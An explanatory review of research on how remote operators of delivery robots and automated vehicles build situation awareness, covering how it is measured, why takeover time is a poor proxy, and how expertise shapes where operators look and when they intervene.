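# How expertise and training affect the speed at which operators build situation awareness

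## What a remote operator has to understand before taking over

A remote operator helps a robot or an automated vehicle from a distance, either by advising its software or by controlling it directly. Companies use remote operators for driverless taxis, shuttles and lorries, and for small delivery robots on city pavements, because none of these machines can yet handle every situation. When the software reaches its limits, the operator joins, often without having seen the scene before. Before acting, the operator has to build what psychologists call situation awareness, which means perceiving what matters in the scene, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. People differ widely in how fast they do this, partly because of their experience and training.

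### A robot at roadworks

A delivery robot may come to pavement that a crew dug up that morning, with a map that does not show the works. Nefedov (2026), writing from inside Avride, a company with hundreds of delivery robots on city streets, describes this hazard in *Context is king* and notes that fresh cement looks just like ordinary grey pavement. Avride's robots send a snapshot every few seconds to a vision-language model, software that turns images into descriptions. If the model flags something unusual, an alert goes to a remote assistant, who can open the live feed. Other robots stop and raise the alert themselves. A speaker in an American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) video gives the example of a tree that has fallen across the pavement. Either way, a person is suddenly looking at a street through a robot's cameras.

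The operator has to notice cones, perhaps a barrier or a gap where one should be, and a patch of ground that is darker and smoother than the rest. Several workers are moving about, one with a hand raised. A lorry is half on the kerb, and someone with a pushchair is coming the other way.

Operators have to understand what they see before they can use it. A smooth patch next to a mixer is wet cement. A raised palm may be a signal for the robot to stop, or it may be meant for the lorry driver, in which case the robot can ignore it. *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) uses hand signals at a construction site to explain why a driverless vehicle might need a human.

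The operator also has to anticipate what will happen shortly. If the lorry is about to reverse, it will block the free strip beside the kerb. The pushchair and the robot may reach the narrowest point at the same time. If the robot drops off the kerb to get round the works, it may be unable to climb back, which would leave it in traffic.

### The three levels of situation awareness

Most of the field uses a model of situation awareness that human-factors researcher Mica Endsley developed with military pilots. Its three levels are perception of the things in the scene (level 1), comprehension of what they mean together (level 2) and projection of what they will do next (level 3). Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, describe what each level involves for a driver. Perception covers the weather and the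 presence and position of pedestrians, vehicles and signs. Comprehension covers how far away they are, which lane the driver needs and how the weather affects road safety. Projection covers the likelihood of a collision, and the time and distance to the next turn.

An accident in Chicago shows how the levels can fail together. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026) describes how a Coco Robotics robot hit a bus shelter on 24 March 2026. The robot's sensors had trouble detecting the glass in the dull light, and a remote operator chose to steer around one of the posts and through the shelter. A Coco vice president blamed both the conditions and the operator's judgement. Presumably the operator did not see the pane. But a person who recognises a bus shelter expects glass between the posts even if none shows on the screen, so better comprehension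 could have made up for poor perception. Coco applied the same idea when it told its operators never to send a robot through a bus shelter, however clear the way looks.

People therefore build the levels of awareness together rather than one at a time. In a study of road videos by Mutzenich and colleagues, ten people described what was happening and what would happen next, and their answers mixed the levels. The researchers concluded that people combine comprehension and prediction as they build awareness of a remote scene. They prefer "prediction" to "projection" because ordinary drivers judge from general experience rather than calculating. Ten people's spoken descriptions are weak evidence about the order of events in the mind, but the conclusion fits the bus shelter example, and the three levels are still useful as a list of what an operator can lack.

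Experience probably speeds up comprehension more than perception or projection. Almost anyone can take in the gist of a natural scene within a fraction of a second, so experience can save little time there. Mutzenich and colleagues conclude from research on drivers that understanding what the other people in the scene are doing takes longer. That understanding also draws on knowledge of similar scenes. An operator who has dealt with wet cement many times does not have to reason from the mixer to the patch. Experience should also speed up projection, because someone who recognizes the kind of scene knows how such scenes usually develop. It speeds up perception less directly, by affecting where people look.

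### Why a quick hand proves little

Most research on handovers from machine to human concerns cars that drive themselves for part of a journey, with a driver in the seat. Its standard measure is takeover time, the time from a request for help to the person's first control action. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) notes that some researchers stop the clock when the driver's hands return to the wheel or press a button. Others wait for the first deliberate input, usually defined as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond a tenth of its travel. Liang and colleagues prefer the second definition, partly because the time drivers need to get their hands ready hardly changes between scenarios, which suggests that it reflects reflex more than thought.

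Time to situation awareness, the measure that matters for a remote operator, is how long a person must view a scene before reaching a set level of understanding. A two-degree turn of the wheel does not prove understanding, and a driver can brake the moment the alarm sounds and find out why afterwards. Measuring this time requires first deciding what the operator needs to know. Spotting wet cement and predicting which way a lorry will move is a higher standard than spotting the cement alone, and takes longer to reach.

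An operator's takeover time can be longer or shorter than the time they need to understand the situation. An excellent operator may understand the roadworks almost at once but rightly wait until the lorry has gone before acting, which makes the takeover time long. Taking over before understanding the situation is the dangerous case. In simulator trials for the British Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), people who had been using a phone often carried on with it even as they took the wheel. This made their takeovers quicker, but the researchers warn that these drivers may not have fully understood what driving the situation required. The warning is tentative because the researchers inferred understanding from behaviour. A manager who judged people by takeover time alone would have rated these drivers highly.

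Both times have to fit within the time budget, which is the time between the request and the moment when action is needed. For a driver in a moving car, the budget is short. The rules for one automated lane-keeping system that Britain has approved allow ten seconds. Liang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the average takeover time was under three seconds, but ten seconds may not be enough for a driver to understand a complicated scene. They propose setting the budget by predicting the takeover time and adding a buffer. For a remote operator, the prediction would also have to include the time needed to understand the scene. The operator of a robot that has stopped short of the cement has more time than the driver of a moving car, but not unlimited time, because the robot may be blocking the only way past the works.

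### Advice or direct control

How much the operator has to understand, and for how long, depends on the kind of help they give. Remote assistance means giving a robot or vehicle information or advice while its own software stays in control. Teleoperation means controlling it directly from a distance, which is also called remote driving when it involves a road vehicle. These terms aren't used consistently. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) uses the terms indirect and direct teleoperation, while *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) uses "teleoperation" for both kinds of help. SAE International, the engineering body whose definitions the industry follows, avoids the word "teleoperation" because writers use it so inconsistently.

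Shi and colleagues distinguish remote assistance from teleoperation by where the operator's input enters the driving software, which senses the surroundings, plans a movement and then acts on the plan. Input at the sensing or planning stage is remote assistance. If the input goes straight to the controllers or to the steering, throttle and brakes, the operator is driving. The distinction doesn't depend on the equipment. An operator might turn a steering wheel to show how to treat a strange object ahead, and this is remote assistance if the vehicle's software uses the movement only as information. At the roadworks, marking the grey patch of cement as impassable or drawing a path around it would be remote assistance, while steering the robot past it with a joystick would be teleoperation.

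Remote operators of driverless cars usually provide assistance. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which draws on replies from seven American companies in 2026, found that remote assistance operators generally do not control steering, braking or acceleration. Tesla's operators are an exception and can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour.

Remote assistants need more than a shallow understanding of the scene, even when they only give advice. When an assistant tells a vehicle that a blocked-looking area is drivable, the vehicle may disregard an object it had correctly detected. Shi and colleagues note that its collision avoidance may then be unreliable, so the assistant has to keep watching. The companies assured Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car had relied on incorrect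 information from a remote assistant when it illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. One incident cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that an operator's misunderstanding can make a vehicle act wrongly even when the operator isn't driving it.

The clearer difference is how long the awareness has to last. A remote driver has to keep all three levels of awareness up to date for as long as the vehicle is moving, because every movement changes the scene, whereas an assistant may only need to understand one question well enough to answer it.

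### Joining cold

In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, Wolf and Diermeyer (2025) found no published description of how a remote handover unfolds, so they asked nine specialists to map one. Their template had five stages: self-driving, a transition to the operator, the operator's work, a transition back, and self-driving again. Remote operators do most of the work of building situation awareness during the first transition, which is also when they are at the greatest disadvantage compared with a driver in the car.

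Mutzenich and colleagues argue that a distracted driver keeps some awareness without trying to, whereas a remote operator "drops in" with none. Even a driver who has been playing a game on a tablet has felt the car slow down, heard the rain and glanced up now and then. Endsley described situation awareness as something people accumulate during a mission. An operator who joins at the moment of failure has accumulated none, and does not know, for example, that the worker with the raised hand has just waved two cyclists through.

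The remote operator also has a poorer view. A camera image gives weaker depth cues than the scene itself, the sound is worse or missing, and the operator cannot feel the vehicle move. The picture arrives late too, with companies reporting average one-way delays of about 0.1 to 0.3 seconds to Markey's office. However, an operator may have cameras facing every way, sensors that detect things no driver could see, and reports from the rest of the fleet. On balance, Mutzenich and colleagues expect remote operators to need longer than drivers in the seat to build situation awareness. They base this on the differences between the two positions, not on a trial that put the same people in both, but their reasoning seems sound for an operator who has seen nothing beforehand.

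Some operators already have some context when they take over. The delivery company in the ASME video has operators monitoring its robots constantly, and at Avride the model attaches a tag to the scene before it alerts anyone. Being told the cause helps an operator begin to understand the situation. In field trials that Mutzenich and colleagues cite, operators took several times longer to grasp the situation when the vehicle could not report what had gone wrong. Takeover times for drivers inside the vehicle are therefore a poor guide to how long a remote operator needs, and the difference is likely to be largest when a request comes with no explanation.

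### Expertise is performance, not years served

The operators who understand the roadworks soonest are not necessarily the longest-serving ones, so long service alone is not a good reason to copy what an operator does. Everyday use of the word "expert" makes speed of understanding and length of service easy to confuse. *An Introduction to the Second Edition of The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise* quotes dictionary definitions of an expert as a person of great skill, a person with long or intense experience, and a person whose judgement others respect, which are qualities that often but not always go together.

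For staffing a control room, it is more useful to define expertise more strictly, as reliably better performance on representative tasks. Representative tasks resemble the requests operators really receive, including the dull ones, not just a few spectacular emergencies. Performance is reliably better if the advantage shows up again on new scenes, so one lucky call does not count. Better performance also has to include accuracy, so an operator who answers in four seconds but sends the robot into the cement does not meet the definition.

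By this definition, an operator with eight years' experience on a quiet campus may be less expert at city roadworks than a colleague with one year downtown. Markey's office wants remote assistance operators for American roads to hold an American driving licence, which it describes as a minimum standard of competence. Requiring a licence may well be sensible, but it does not distinguish operators who read an unfamiliar scene quickly and correctly from those who don't.

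### The order of work

A company that wants operators who build situation awareness quickly, or a regulator who has to judge whether it has them, first needs a way to measure situation awareness, because without one a quick operator looks the same as a hasty one. The measure makes it possible to find the strongest performers and study where they look, what they remember and how they decide. The next question is whether the job can teach this skill at all. People learn to trust a visible sign only if it reliably predicts something and they find out whether they read it correctly. If the job meets both conditions, it makes sense to choose recruits for this skill and pay for training, including training for situations that nobody has rehearsed. An experienced operator who has seen a hundred roadworks may take the next one for the usual kind when it is not, so the company also needs safeguards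 against confident misreading. It has to keep practice varied once operators are at work so that they stay prepared for unusual cases. Most of the evidence on these steps comes from drivers, pilots, firefighters and chess players, and how far it applies to a person watching a robot's camera feed has to be judged separately for each finding.

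## Measuring how fast an operator builds situation awareness

The most direct way to measure how long someone needs to understand a scene is to vary how long they see it. A tester shows recorded clips of different lengths, stops each one without warning, and asks the viewer to rebuild the final scene or predict what comes next. Time to situation awareness is the clip length at which accuracy reaches the level the job requires. The viewer doesn't operate any controls, so fast reactions don't improve the score.

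### Viewing-time tests

For the robot at the roadworks, the clips would come from its own cameras and appear on the operator's usual display. The operator might mark the cement, the workers and the pushchair on a plan of the pavement, then say which way the lorry is about to move. Clips of different lengths should appear in random order, because people who know how long they have may look at the scene differently. Ideally, the short and long versions of a clip end on the same frame, so that the right answer stays the same and only the viewing time changes. Different people then have to watch each version, since anyone who saw both would remember the scene.

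Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, ran a test of this kind with 34 drivers aged 20 to 31 at an engineering university. Each driver watched 24 animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from a car in the middle lane with four or six other cars around it. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each one, the drivers placed cars on a plan of the road and marked each as slower than, faster than, or the same speed as their own. Software matched the placed cars to those in the clip so that the total distance between them was as small as possible, then added up the errors.

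Participants took longer to understand some parts of the scene than others. After about three seconds, they knew which lanes the cars were in. They stopped getting better at counting the cars after about seven seconds and at placing them after about twelve. Their judgements of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds, and in 23 of the 24 scenes the group that saw the longer version judged speed more accurately. Lu and colleagues explain that people have to find the cars before they can track them. The eye-tracking data fit this explanation, since participants first divided their gaze about equally between the road and the mirrors and later looked mostly at the road.

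Even one person looking at one scene therefore takes different amounts of time to build different parts of situation awareness. In this experiment, seven seconds was enough only to learn the number of cars and their rough layout, although researchers sometimes give it as the time a distracted driver needs. Someone who has counted the cars correctly may still not know which one is about to draw level.

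Participants who drove more often made smaller errors in position and speed, which is modest evidence that experience helps. Those who felt they had too little time or found the task hard did not do measurably worse, so participants' impressions were a poor guide to their performance.

A remote operator would probably need longer than these drivers did, because nobody distracted the participants, they knew they would have to rebuild the scene, and the cars never changed lane or speed. But the test may have underestimated their awareness, since they had to mentally convert a driver's view into an overhead view and remember it while they moved the sliders. Ranking individual operators would require many more clips. Each participant saw only four at each length, which is enough for a group average but not for a reliable curve for one person.

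*Take over!* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020), a follow-up study, added hazards and a driving decision to the task. Thirty-two participants watched 28 clips, and in 16 of them the car ahead braked to a standstill. Before rebuilding the scene, participants had five seconds to choose between steering left, steering right, braking and not intervening. The hazard hardly affected how well they rebuilt the scene, except after one-second clips. At the end of the one-second clips, 10% of participants were looking in the rear-view mirror when there was a hazard, compared with 48% when there was none. After three to nine seconds of viewing, participants decided correctly in 75–80% of the hazard clips and about 95% of the others.

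People who rebuilt the scene well did not always decide well. Better decisions correlated with smaller errors about speed (−0.43), but not with smaller errors about the number or position of cars. In the clips where a car blocked the left lane and the only way out was to the right, participants steered right 90 times. In 31% of those cases, they left out the blocking car when they rebuilt the scene. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because participants steered into the blocked lane only four times. Some must have used information they could not reproduce afterwards. A rebuilding test can therefore underrate an operator, so it makes sense to ask for a decision as well.

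### Counting the hazards people notice

Other researchers count how many latent hazards people notice. A latent hazard is a danger that has not yet appeared but is signalled by something visible, such as a parked van that could hide a pedestrian. At the roadworks, it might be the gap behind the lorry, where a worker could step out. Noticing this hazard takes comprehension and prediction as well as perception, because the gap is still empty.

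In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016) looked for the shortest warning that gives drivers the same awareness as if they had been driving all along. One group drove a simulator throughout. The others did a task inside the car for more than a minute without looking at the road, then took control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard. The drivers who had driven throughout detected nearly 40% more hazards, judging by their eye movements, than those who had four seconds. Lu and colleagues report that drivers taking over needed at least eight seconds to match the group that drove throughout. Researchers could use the same design in a control room by comparing operators who join partway through with operators who have watched the same feed from the start.

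In *An empirical exploration of the impact of transition of control*, Vlakveld, Vissers and colleagues (2015) compared three ways of telling whether someone had noticed a hazard. Ninety experienced drivers watched 13 animated clips, each containing a latent hazard that never developed. About half the clips broke off for five seconds while the driver read words aloud, then resumed two, four or six seconds before the hazard could have developed. An eye tracker recorded whether drivers looked at the right place. Drivers pressed a key when they thought a hazard might develop, and after each clip they described anything they had hoped would not happen.

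Drivers with two seconds to recover looked at 47% of the hazards, compared with 60% in clips without a break. Those with four seconds did almost as well after a break as without one, which suggests recovery, but those with six seconds dropped from 69% to 52%, a larger fall than in the two-second group. The six-second group had only 20 people, and the fall was not statistically significant. A non-significant difference does not show that awareness had recovered. A minimum time based on when a significant difference disappears will therefore be too short if the sample is small.

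In the simulator study that Vlakveld and colleagues recommended as the next step, 50 people played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself, and had to take over as they approached each of eight latent hazards. They looked at 29% of the hazards with four seconds' warning and 47% with six, so awareness was still growing between four and six seconds. The study had no group that drove throughout, so it cannot show when awareness would have been complete.

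The three measures in the laboratory study agreed poorly, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.37. People may glance at something because it is bright or moving, without seeing any danger. They may press a key in response to something else in the scene. They also soon forget a danger that came to nothing, so they may not report it later. Training studies measure results with hazard perception tests, which often rely on just one such response, so a person who scores well on one test may not score well on another.

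### Questions, ratings and eye tracking

Rebuilding a scene is a variant of Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the best-known measure in the field. In SAGAT, the tester freezes a simulation, hides the screens and asks questions that have right and wrong answers. In *The Relationship Between Takeover Request Lead Time and Drivers' Situation Awareness*, Tan and Zhang used questions for all three levels. For a car ahead, they asked whether its turn signal was on, what its driver intended to do, and what the participant would have to do in response. A tester might ask the operator at the roadworks whether a worker had a hand raised, whom the signal was for, and whether the robot would have to wait.

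SAGAT depends on memory, so an operator who understood the scene but forgot a detail scores lower. It also measures awareness only at the moments when the task is paused. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* points out that these interruptions are a problem in real traffic. A company can freeze a recorded feed or a simulator, but it can't freeze the traffic around a robot on a real street.

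In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the tester asks questions without freezing the task or hiding the display, and usually times the answers. An operator who knows where to look answers quickly without having memorised the detail, which is closer to how people work at a screen. However, the questions add to the workload and can create the awareness they are supposed to measure, since a question about a lorry makes the operator look at it.

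Operators using the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) rate their own awareness after the task. The method is easy to administer and does not interrupt the task, but operators cannot lower their ratings for something they never noticed. An operator who missed a patch of wet cement but happened to steer round it may give a high rating because the outcome was good.

Eye tracking records attention continuously without requiring the operator to answer questions. It shows where someone looked but not what they understood, and it can miss things they noticed in their peripheral vision. In the first viewing-time study, Lu and colleagues could use eye data from only 21 of the 34 participants. They had a better tracker for the follow-up but still could not tell which of several distant cars a person was looking at.

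The evidence favours SAGAT, with reservations. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 review of 14 earlier reviews, covered 38 tools and found little evidence of validity for most of them, but more for SAGAT than for any other. SAGAT was more sensitive than real-time questions such as SPAM, and better at predicting performance. But all the supporting evidence came from reviews whose independence the 2026 reviewers question, and Endsley, who invented SAGAT, has also reviewed it. Self-ratings such as SART did worse. In most studies SART scores did not correlate significantly with SAGAT or SPAM scores, and they seem to reflect confidence and workload instead. Researchers have used most of the 38 tools on healthcare staff, and far fewer on pilots or drivers, so a company would have to check any of them on its own operators.

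Even a sound measure of awareness only partly predicts performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combines 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and performance. That association is useful for comparing groups, but an operator with a high score can still make a bad decision or carry out a good one badly. Test scores should therefore supplement records of what operators do on the job.

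### Why takeover time is a poor substitute

Takeover time is much easier to collect than any of these measures, because the control system logs it automatically. But it varies too much to be a good measure of understanding, since traffic, urgency, the type of alarm and what the driver was doing beforehand all affect it. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which study means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds. On average, drivers in those studies responded in less than half the time that Lu's participants needed to count the cars around them reliably.

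Takeover time also depends on how much time people think they have. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, drivers took 2.10 seconds on average when they had five seconds to take over and 2.89 seconds when they had seven. If a company gave its operators more time, their takeover times could rise even if they understood the scene just as quickly.

In *The effects of takeover request lead time on drivers' situation awareness*, Tan and Zhang (2022) show that takeover time can keep rising after situation awareness stops improving. Thirty participants in an online experiment played a phone game until a message told them to take over and leave the motorway, with between 6 and 60 seconds' notice. They pressed a key when they felt ready, and the video froze for SAGAT questions. They answered 64% correctly with 6 seconds' notice and 84% with 16. Awareness then levelled off, and was down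 to 67% with 60 seconds' notice, but takeover times rose throughout the range. Beyond about 16 seconds, takeover time reflected the length of the notice more than how well the driver understood the road.

Participants could go on with their game after the message, so the 16 seconds are not a viewing time. They also had to answer different questions from Lu's participants, including whether their speed suited the exit. Some participants in the online experiment took over before they had enough awareness, even though they had time left. Novices also sometimes step in early, but less effectively.

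Liang and colleagues note that takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses, so a time budget based on the mean leaves some drivers without enough time. Time to situation awareness may well have a similar tail. A company should therefore report both the average and the time by which, say, nine in ten operators reach the required level.

### Speed and final level

A simple curve shows what a viewing-time test should report. Suppose that the share of the relevant facts an operator knows after t seconds of viewing is

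A(t) = Amax(1 − exp(−(t − t0)/τ)), for t greater than t0.

Here t0 is the short delay before the operator takes in anything useful, set at 0.5 seconds, and Amax is the level the operator would approach with unlimited viewing. A smaller time constant τ (tau) means a faster rise. The operator reaches 80% of Amax when the part in brackets equals 0.8, so the exponential term is 0.2. This happens when t − t0 is τ times the natural logarithm of 5, or 1.61τ. The time to reach 80% is therefore t0 + 1.61τ, or about 3.7 seconds for τ = 2 and 8.5 seconds for τ = 5.

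By this measure, the operator with τ = 2 is more than twice as fast. But 80% of Amax is relative to each operator's own maximum, which may be low. Suppose the fast operator never learns more than 70% of the facts, however long the clip, while the slow one approaches 95%. The figures below are invented but follow from the formula.

| | Fast operator (τ = 2, Amax = 70%) | Slow operator (τ = 5, Amax = 95%) |
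|---|---|---|
| Known after 3 seconds | 50% | 37% |
| Known after 5 seconds | 63% | 56% |
| Known after 12 seconds | 70% | 85% |
| Known after 20 seconds | 70% | 93% |
| Time to know 75% | never | 8.3 seconds |

The curves cross at about 6.5 seconds, so testers would choose the first operator if they used only five-second clips and the second if they used only twelve-second clips. Which operator is better depends on the job. If a robot has stopped safely and the operator must know at least 75% of the facts before acting, the first operator never reaches that level. If a remote driver has four seconds to avoid something, the first operator is the better choice, although neither knows much by then.

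Problems with speed and with final level may also need different remedies. A low τ with a low Amax suggests that the operator stops looking too soon or does not know what some of the signs mean, while a high τ with a high Amax suggests that the operator understands the scene but searches it inefficiently. A single score would hide this difference, making it hard to tell what a training course had changed.

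To estimate both numbers, a tester needs some clips short enough to catch the rise and others long enough to reach the plateau. Lu's longest clips were long enough for car counts to level off, but judgments of the cars' speed were still improving at 20 seconds, so those data don't give a final level for speed. The tester should therefore fit a separate curve for each kind of knowledge. Real curves may not have this exact shape, so the tester should also check that the formula fits the scores before relying on τ.

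### Guessing and practice

Guessing raises scores most when viewers know least, so it makes slow operators look faster than they are. With four possible answers, someone who has seen nothing will get about 25% right by guessing. If viewers guess whenever they do not know, their expected score is 25% plus three quarters of A(t), the share of answers they know, so someone who knows 60% of the answers scores 70% on average. The tester can correct for this only if the guesses are random.

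People who are unsure often fall back on a safe or typical answer. In Lu's hazard clips, participants chose to brake about a fifth of the time when steering was the right answer. They did best on the clips where braking was right, but some of those correct answers may have come from the same default. A tester can detect this by comparing how often someone gives an answer when it is right with how often they give it when it is wrong. In a rebuilding task, this means also counting the cars that people place where there were none.

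Experienced operators can guess particularly well because they know what usually happens at roadworks. To measure how many questions they can answer from general knowledge, testers can ask some of the questions without showing the clip. The test should also include scenes in which the usual answer is wrong, such as a lorry that looks ready to reverse but pulls forward, to distinguish operators who have looked properly from those relying on habit.

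Improvement from practising the test itself can look like faster situation awareness. Tan and Zhang found that participants generally scored lower on their first two trials than on later ones, even though they had practised beforehand. Every trial used the same questions, so participants may have learned to watch the turn signals and the speedometer. Lu's participants also decided faster when they saw the hazard clips a second time, and Lu and colleagues suggest this could be due to learning. Some people also use tricks unrelated to the road. Lu's team had to exclude two participants from the first viewing-time study because they had used their hands and fingers as memory aids.

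Testers can limit these effects by giving enough warm-up trials for scores to settle, and by shuffling the clips so that practice does not favour clips of one length. They can then plot scores against trial number to see whether people are still improving. To judge a training course, testers should also give the test twice to a comparison group that does not take the course, with new scenes and partly new questions the second time. If that group improves as much as the trained operators, the course has probably not made anyone faster at understanding a scene.

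## What experienced operators look at, and when they step in

A company that can measure situation awareness can identify its strongest operators and study what they do differently. The easiest things to observe are where they look and when they intervene. Researchers have tracked drivers' eyes for more than fifty years, and the most consistent difference they have found between experienced drivers and beginners is that experienced drivers look further to each side. Researchers know much less about when skilled people step in to help a robot, but a recent study of robot supervisors suggests that experienced ones may act later than beginners.

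### How drivers scan the road

An eye tracker records fixations (brief pauses on one spot) and the jumps between them. Researchers use these to calculate how long each fixation lasts and how widely the fixations spread across the scene. In 1972, Mourant and Rockwell compared four experienced drivers with six learners on real roads. The experienced drivers searched more widely from side to side, while the learners' gaze varied more up and down. The learners had hardly driven before, so their trouble controlling the car may explain why their gaze varied more vertically.

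Crundall and Underwood (1998), in *Effects of experience and processing demands on visual information acquisition in drivers*, recorded 16 new drivers, licensed for about two months, and 16 drivers with about nine years' experience on a 20-minute drive over several types of road. The new drivers were less likely to change their visual search when the road became more demanding. A remote operator with the same weakness would scan a busy building site much as they would an empty pavement.

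Other researchers score whether a driver looks at one critical place. In a driving simulator, Pradhan and colleagues (2005) found that novices were less likely than experienced drivers to glance at places where a latent hazard might be. Such studies may count a glance only if the driver makes it in a "launch zone", the stretch of road where the driver should start looking to have time to respond. Cao, Samuel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hazard Perception in Driving* that no established standard exists for setting these zones, which makes scores hard to compare across studies.

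Robbins and Chapman (2019), in *How does drivers’ visual search change as a function of experience?*, tested the early claims by collecting 18 studies, with about 320 drivers each in the novice and experienced groups. They counted people with less than three years' experience as novices. The table gives the pooled differences between the groups, measured in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean that experienced drivers scored higher.

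| Early claim | Studies pooled | 95% confidence interval | Upheld? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced drivers search more widely from side to side | 8 | 0.29 to 2.05 | Yes |
| Novices' fixations last longer | 8 | −0.44 to 0.03 | No |
| Novices search more up and down | 8 | −0.68 to 0.12 | No |
| Novices make fewer fixations | 5 | −0.13 to 0.46 | No |

Even the difference in side-to-side search is less certain than the table suggests. Seven more studies measured this kind of search but did not report enough data to be pooled, and six of them found no significant difference. Leaving them out probably made the pooled difference look larger than it is. When Robbins and Chapman also removed the studies with learners, driving instructors or police drivers, the lower end of the interval fell to 0.01.

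The lack of a clear overall difference in fixation length is also tentative. Experienced drivers had shorter fixations in studies where people drove a real car or a simulator with a wide view, but there was no reliable difference in studies where people only watched clips or pictures on a smaller screen. Side-to-side search followed the same pattern, although the gap between the two kinds of study was not statistically significant for either measure.

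Experience may make little visible difference to how widely a remote assistant scans a single monitor, because the assistant is in much the same position as the people who watched clips. A remote driver surrounded by screens is more like the participants in the simulator studies. Robbins and Chapman left out glances at particular objects because researchers categorise them in too many ways, so their results neither support nor weaken the finding about latent hazards.

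### Looking at what matters

Measures that cover the whole scene can hide the effects of experience, because they count a glance at a shop sign the same as a glance at a worker's raised hand. Gegenfurtner, Lehtinen and Säljö (2011), in *Expertise Differences in the Comprehension of Visualizations*, combined 73 sets of eye-tracking data from sport, medicine, transport and other fields, and separated relevant from irrelevant parts of a scene where the data allowed. They expressed each difference between experts and novices as a correlation, where zero means no difference and a negative value means experts had the lower value.

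Experts made about as many fixations as novices overall (−0.04), and theirs were barely shorter (−0.09). But they made far more (0.53) and longer (0.27) fixations on relevant areas, and fewer (−0.31) and shorter (−0.43) ones on irrelevant areas. These opposite effects largely cancel out in an average, which may be why driving studies disagree about fixation length. Cao and colleagues cite one study in which experienced drivers had longer fixations than learners and another in which they had shorter ones. Trainers therefore have no good reason to tell operators just to move their eyes faster.

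Experts also reached the relevant area sooner (−0.31) and made longer jumps between fixations (0.30). Gegenfurtner and colleagues take this as a sign that experts pick up information from outside the centre of their vision, and cite research in which chess grandmasters located the pieces giving check without moving their eyes. At the roadworks, an experienced operator might notice the mixer at the edge of the image and look straight at the ground beside it, probably because they remember where the cement was in similar scenes.

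These figures come from fewer people than the size of the review suggests. The result for fixations on relevant areas is based on 185 people, and the result for irrelevant areas on only 65. The average study had 11 experts and 12 novices. Differences in accuracy were also smaller in transport (a correlation of 0.30) than in sport (0.48), so remote operators are unlikely to show gaps as large as those between expert and novice athletes.

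The transport studies also show that years of experience are a poor guide to expertise. The people researchers classed as intermediate averaged slightly more years of experience (12.7) than those classed as experts (12.5).

### A robot in four tunnels

Eye movements show how people gather information, but not whether they use it to intervene at the right moment. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied the decision to intervene at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They recruited 27 staff and doctoral students from CSIRO and Monash University to supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four unknown tunnels. The software and maps came from CSIRO's entry in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an American contest for robots that explore underground. Participants could see the robot's planned path,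 camera feeds and status, and a three-dimensional map that grew as the robot moved.

The robot was supposed to explore as much of each tunnel as possible within a time limit, and in each one it eventually ran into trouble. It got stuck in a narrow passage in one tunnel, at a dead end in another, and near an obstacle after struggling with a slope in a third. In the fourth, it kept moving but chose a long route it had already explored instead of a short unexplored one.

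Participants could intervene once per tunnel by placing waypoints on the map for the robot to follow. Until they intervened, they all watched the same recording of the robot. The simulation stopped when a participant intervened, and the researchers later ran it forward to see how much ground the robot would have covered with that help. They compared the timing of the interventions with a baseline set by the scenario designers, the moment when the robot had been stuck at the failure point for ten seconds.

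The researchers sorted participants by their self-reported background in robotics, AI and similar simulations into 11 novices, 11 intermediates and 5 experienced users. Novices stepped in earliest. The other two groups waited until closer to the baseline, and the difference was statistically significant. Novices explained their decisions by pointing to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping or being near a wall. But the robot also hesitated at other points before it failed, so some novices probably mistook a delay for a failure.

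More experienced participants gave the robot time to recover on its own. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. An experienced participant stepped in because the robot was navigating inefficiently, but after another tunnel thought that waiting a little longer might have made the intervention unnecessary.

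The groups also directed the robot differently. Most people placed their waypoints near the robot, but experienced users turned it away from the trouble, while novices and intermediates often pointed it the wrong way, such as into the narrow passage in the first tunnel. According to Jiang and colleagues, the robot covered significantly more ground with help from experienced or intermediate users than with help from novices or with none. With novices' help, it did not cover significantly more ground than it did alone (p = 0.13).

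The robot did better alone than with human help in the tunnel where it chose the long route. Only a few participants recognised that mistake, which came late in the run and did not leave the robot stuck. An operator who waits for a robot to stop will miss errors like this.

Novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10 on average, about the same as experienced users (6.8) and higher than intermediates (4.2). Only 19 of the 27 participants answered, so the averages are rough, but they give managers another reason not to rely on how confident an operator feels. Most participants also preferred that the robot ask for help. They would then not have to notice every problem themselves, but they would still have to decide what to do about it.

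### How far to trust the tunnel study

The experienced group had only five people, so one unusually patient person could have shifted its average. The researchers also relied on participants' own reports of their experience rather than a separate performance test, so the five may not be experts in the stricter sense of reliably doing better. The designers who set the baseline knew the robot well, and experienced users of the same simulator may simply have shared their idea of when the robot had failed.

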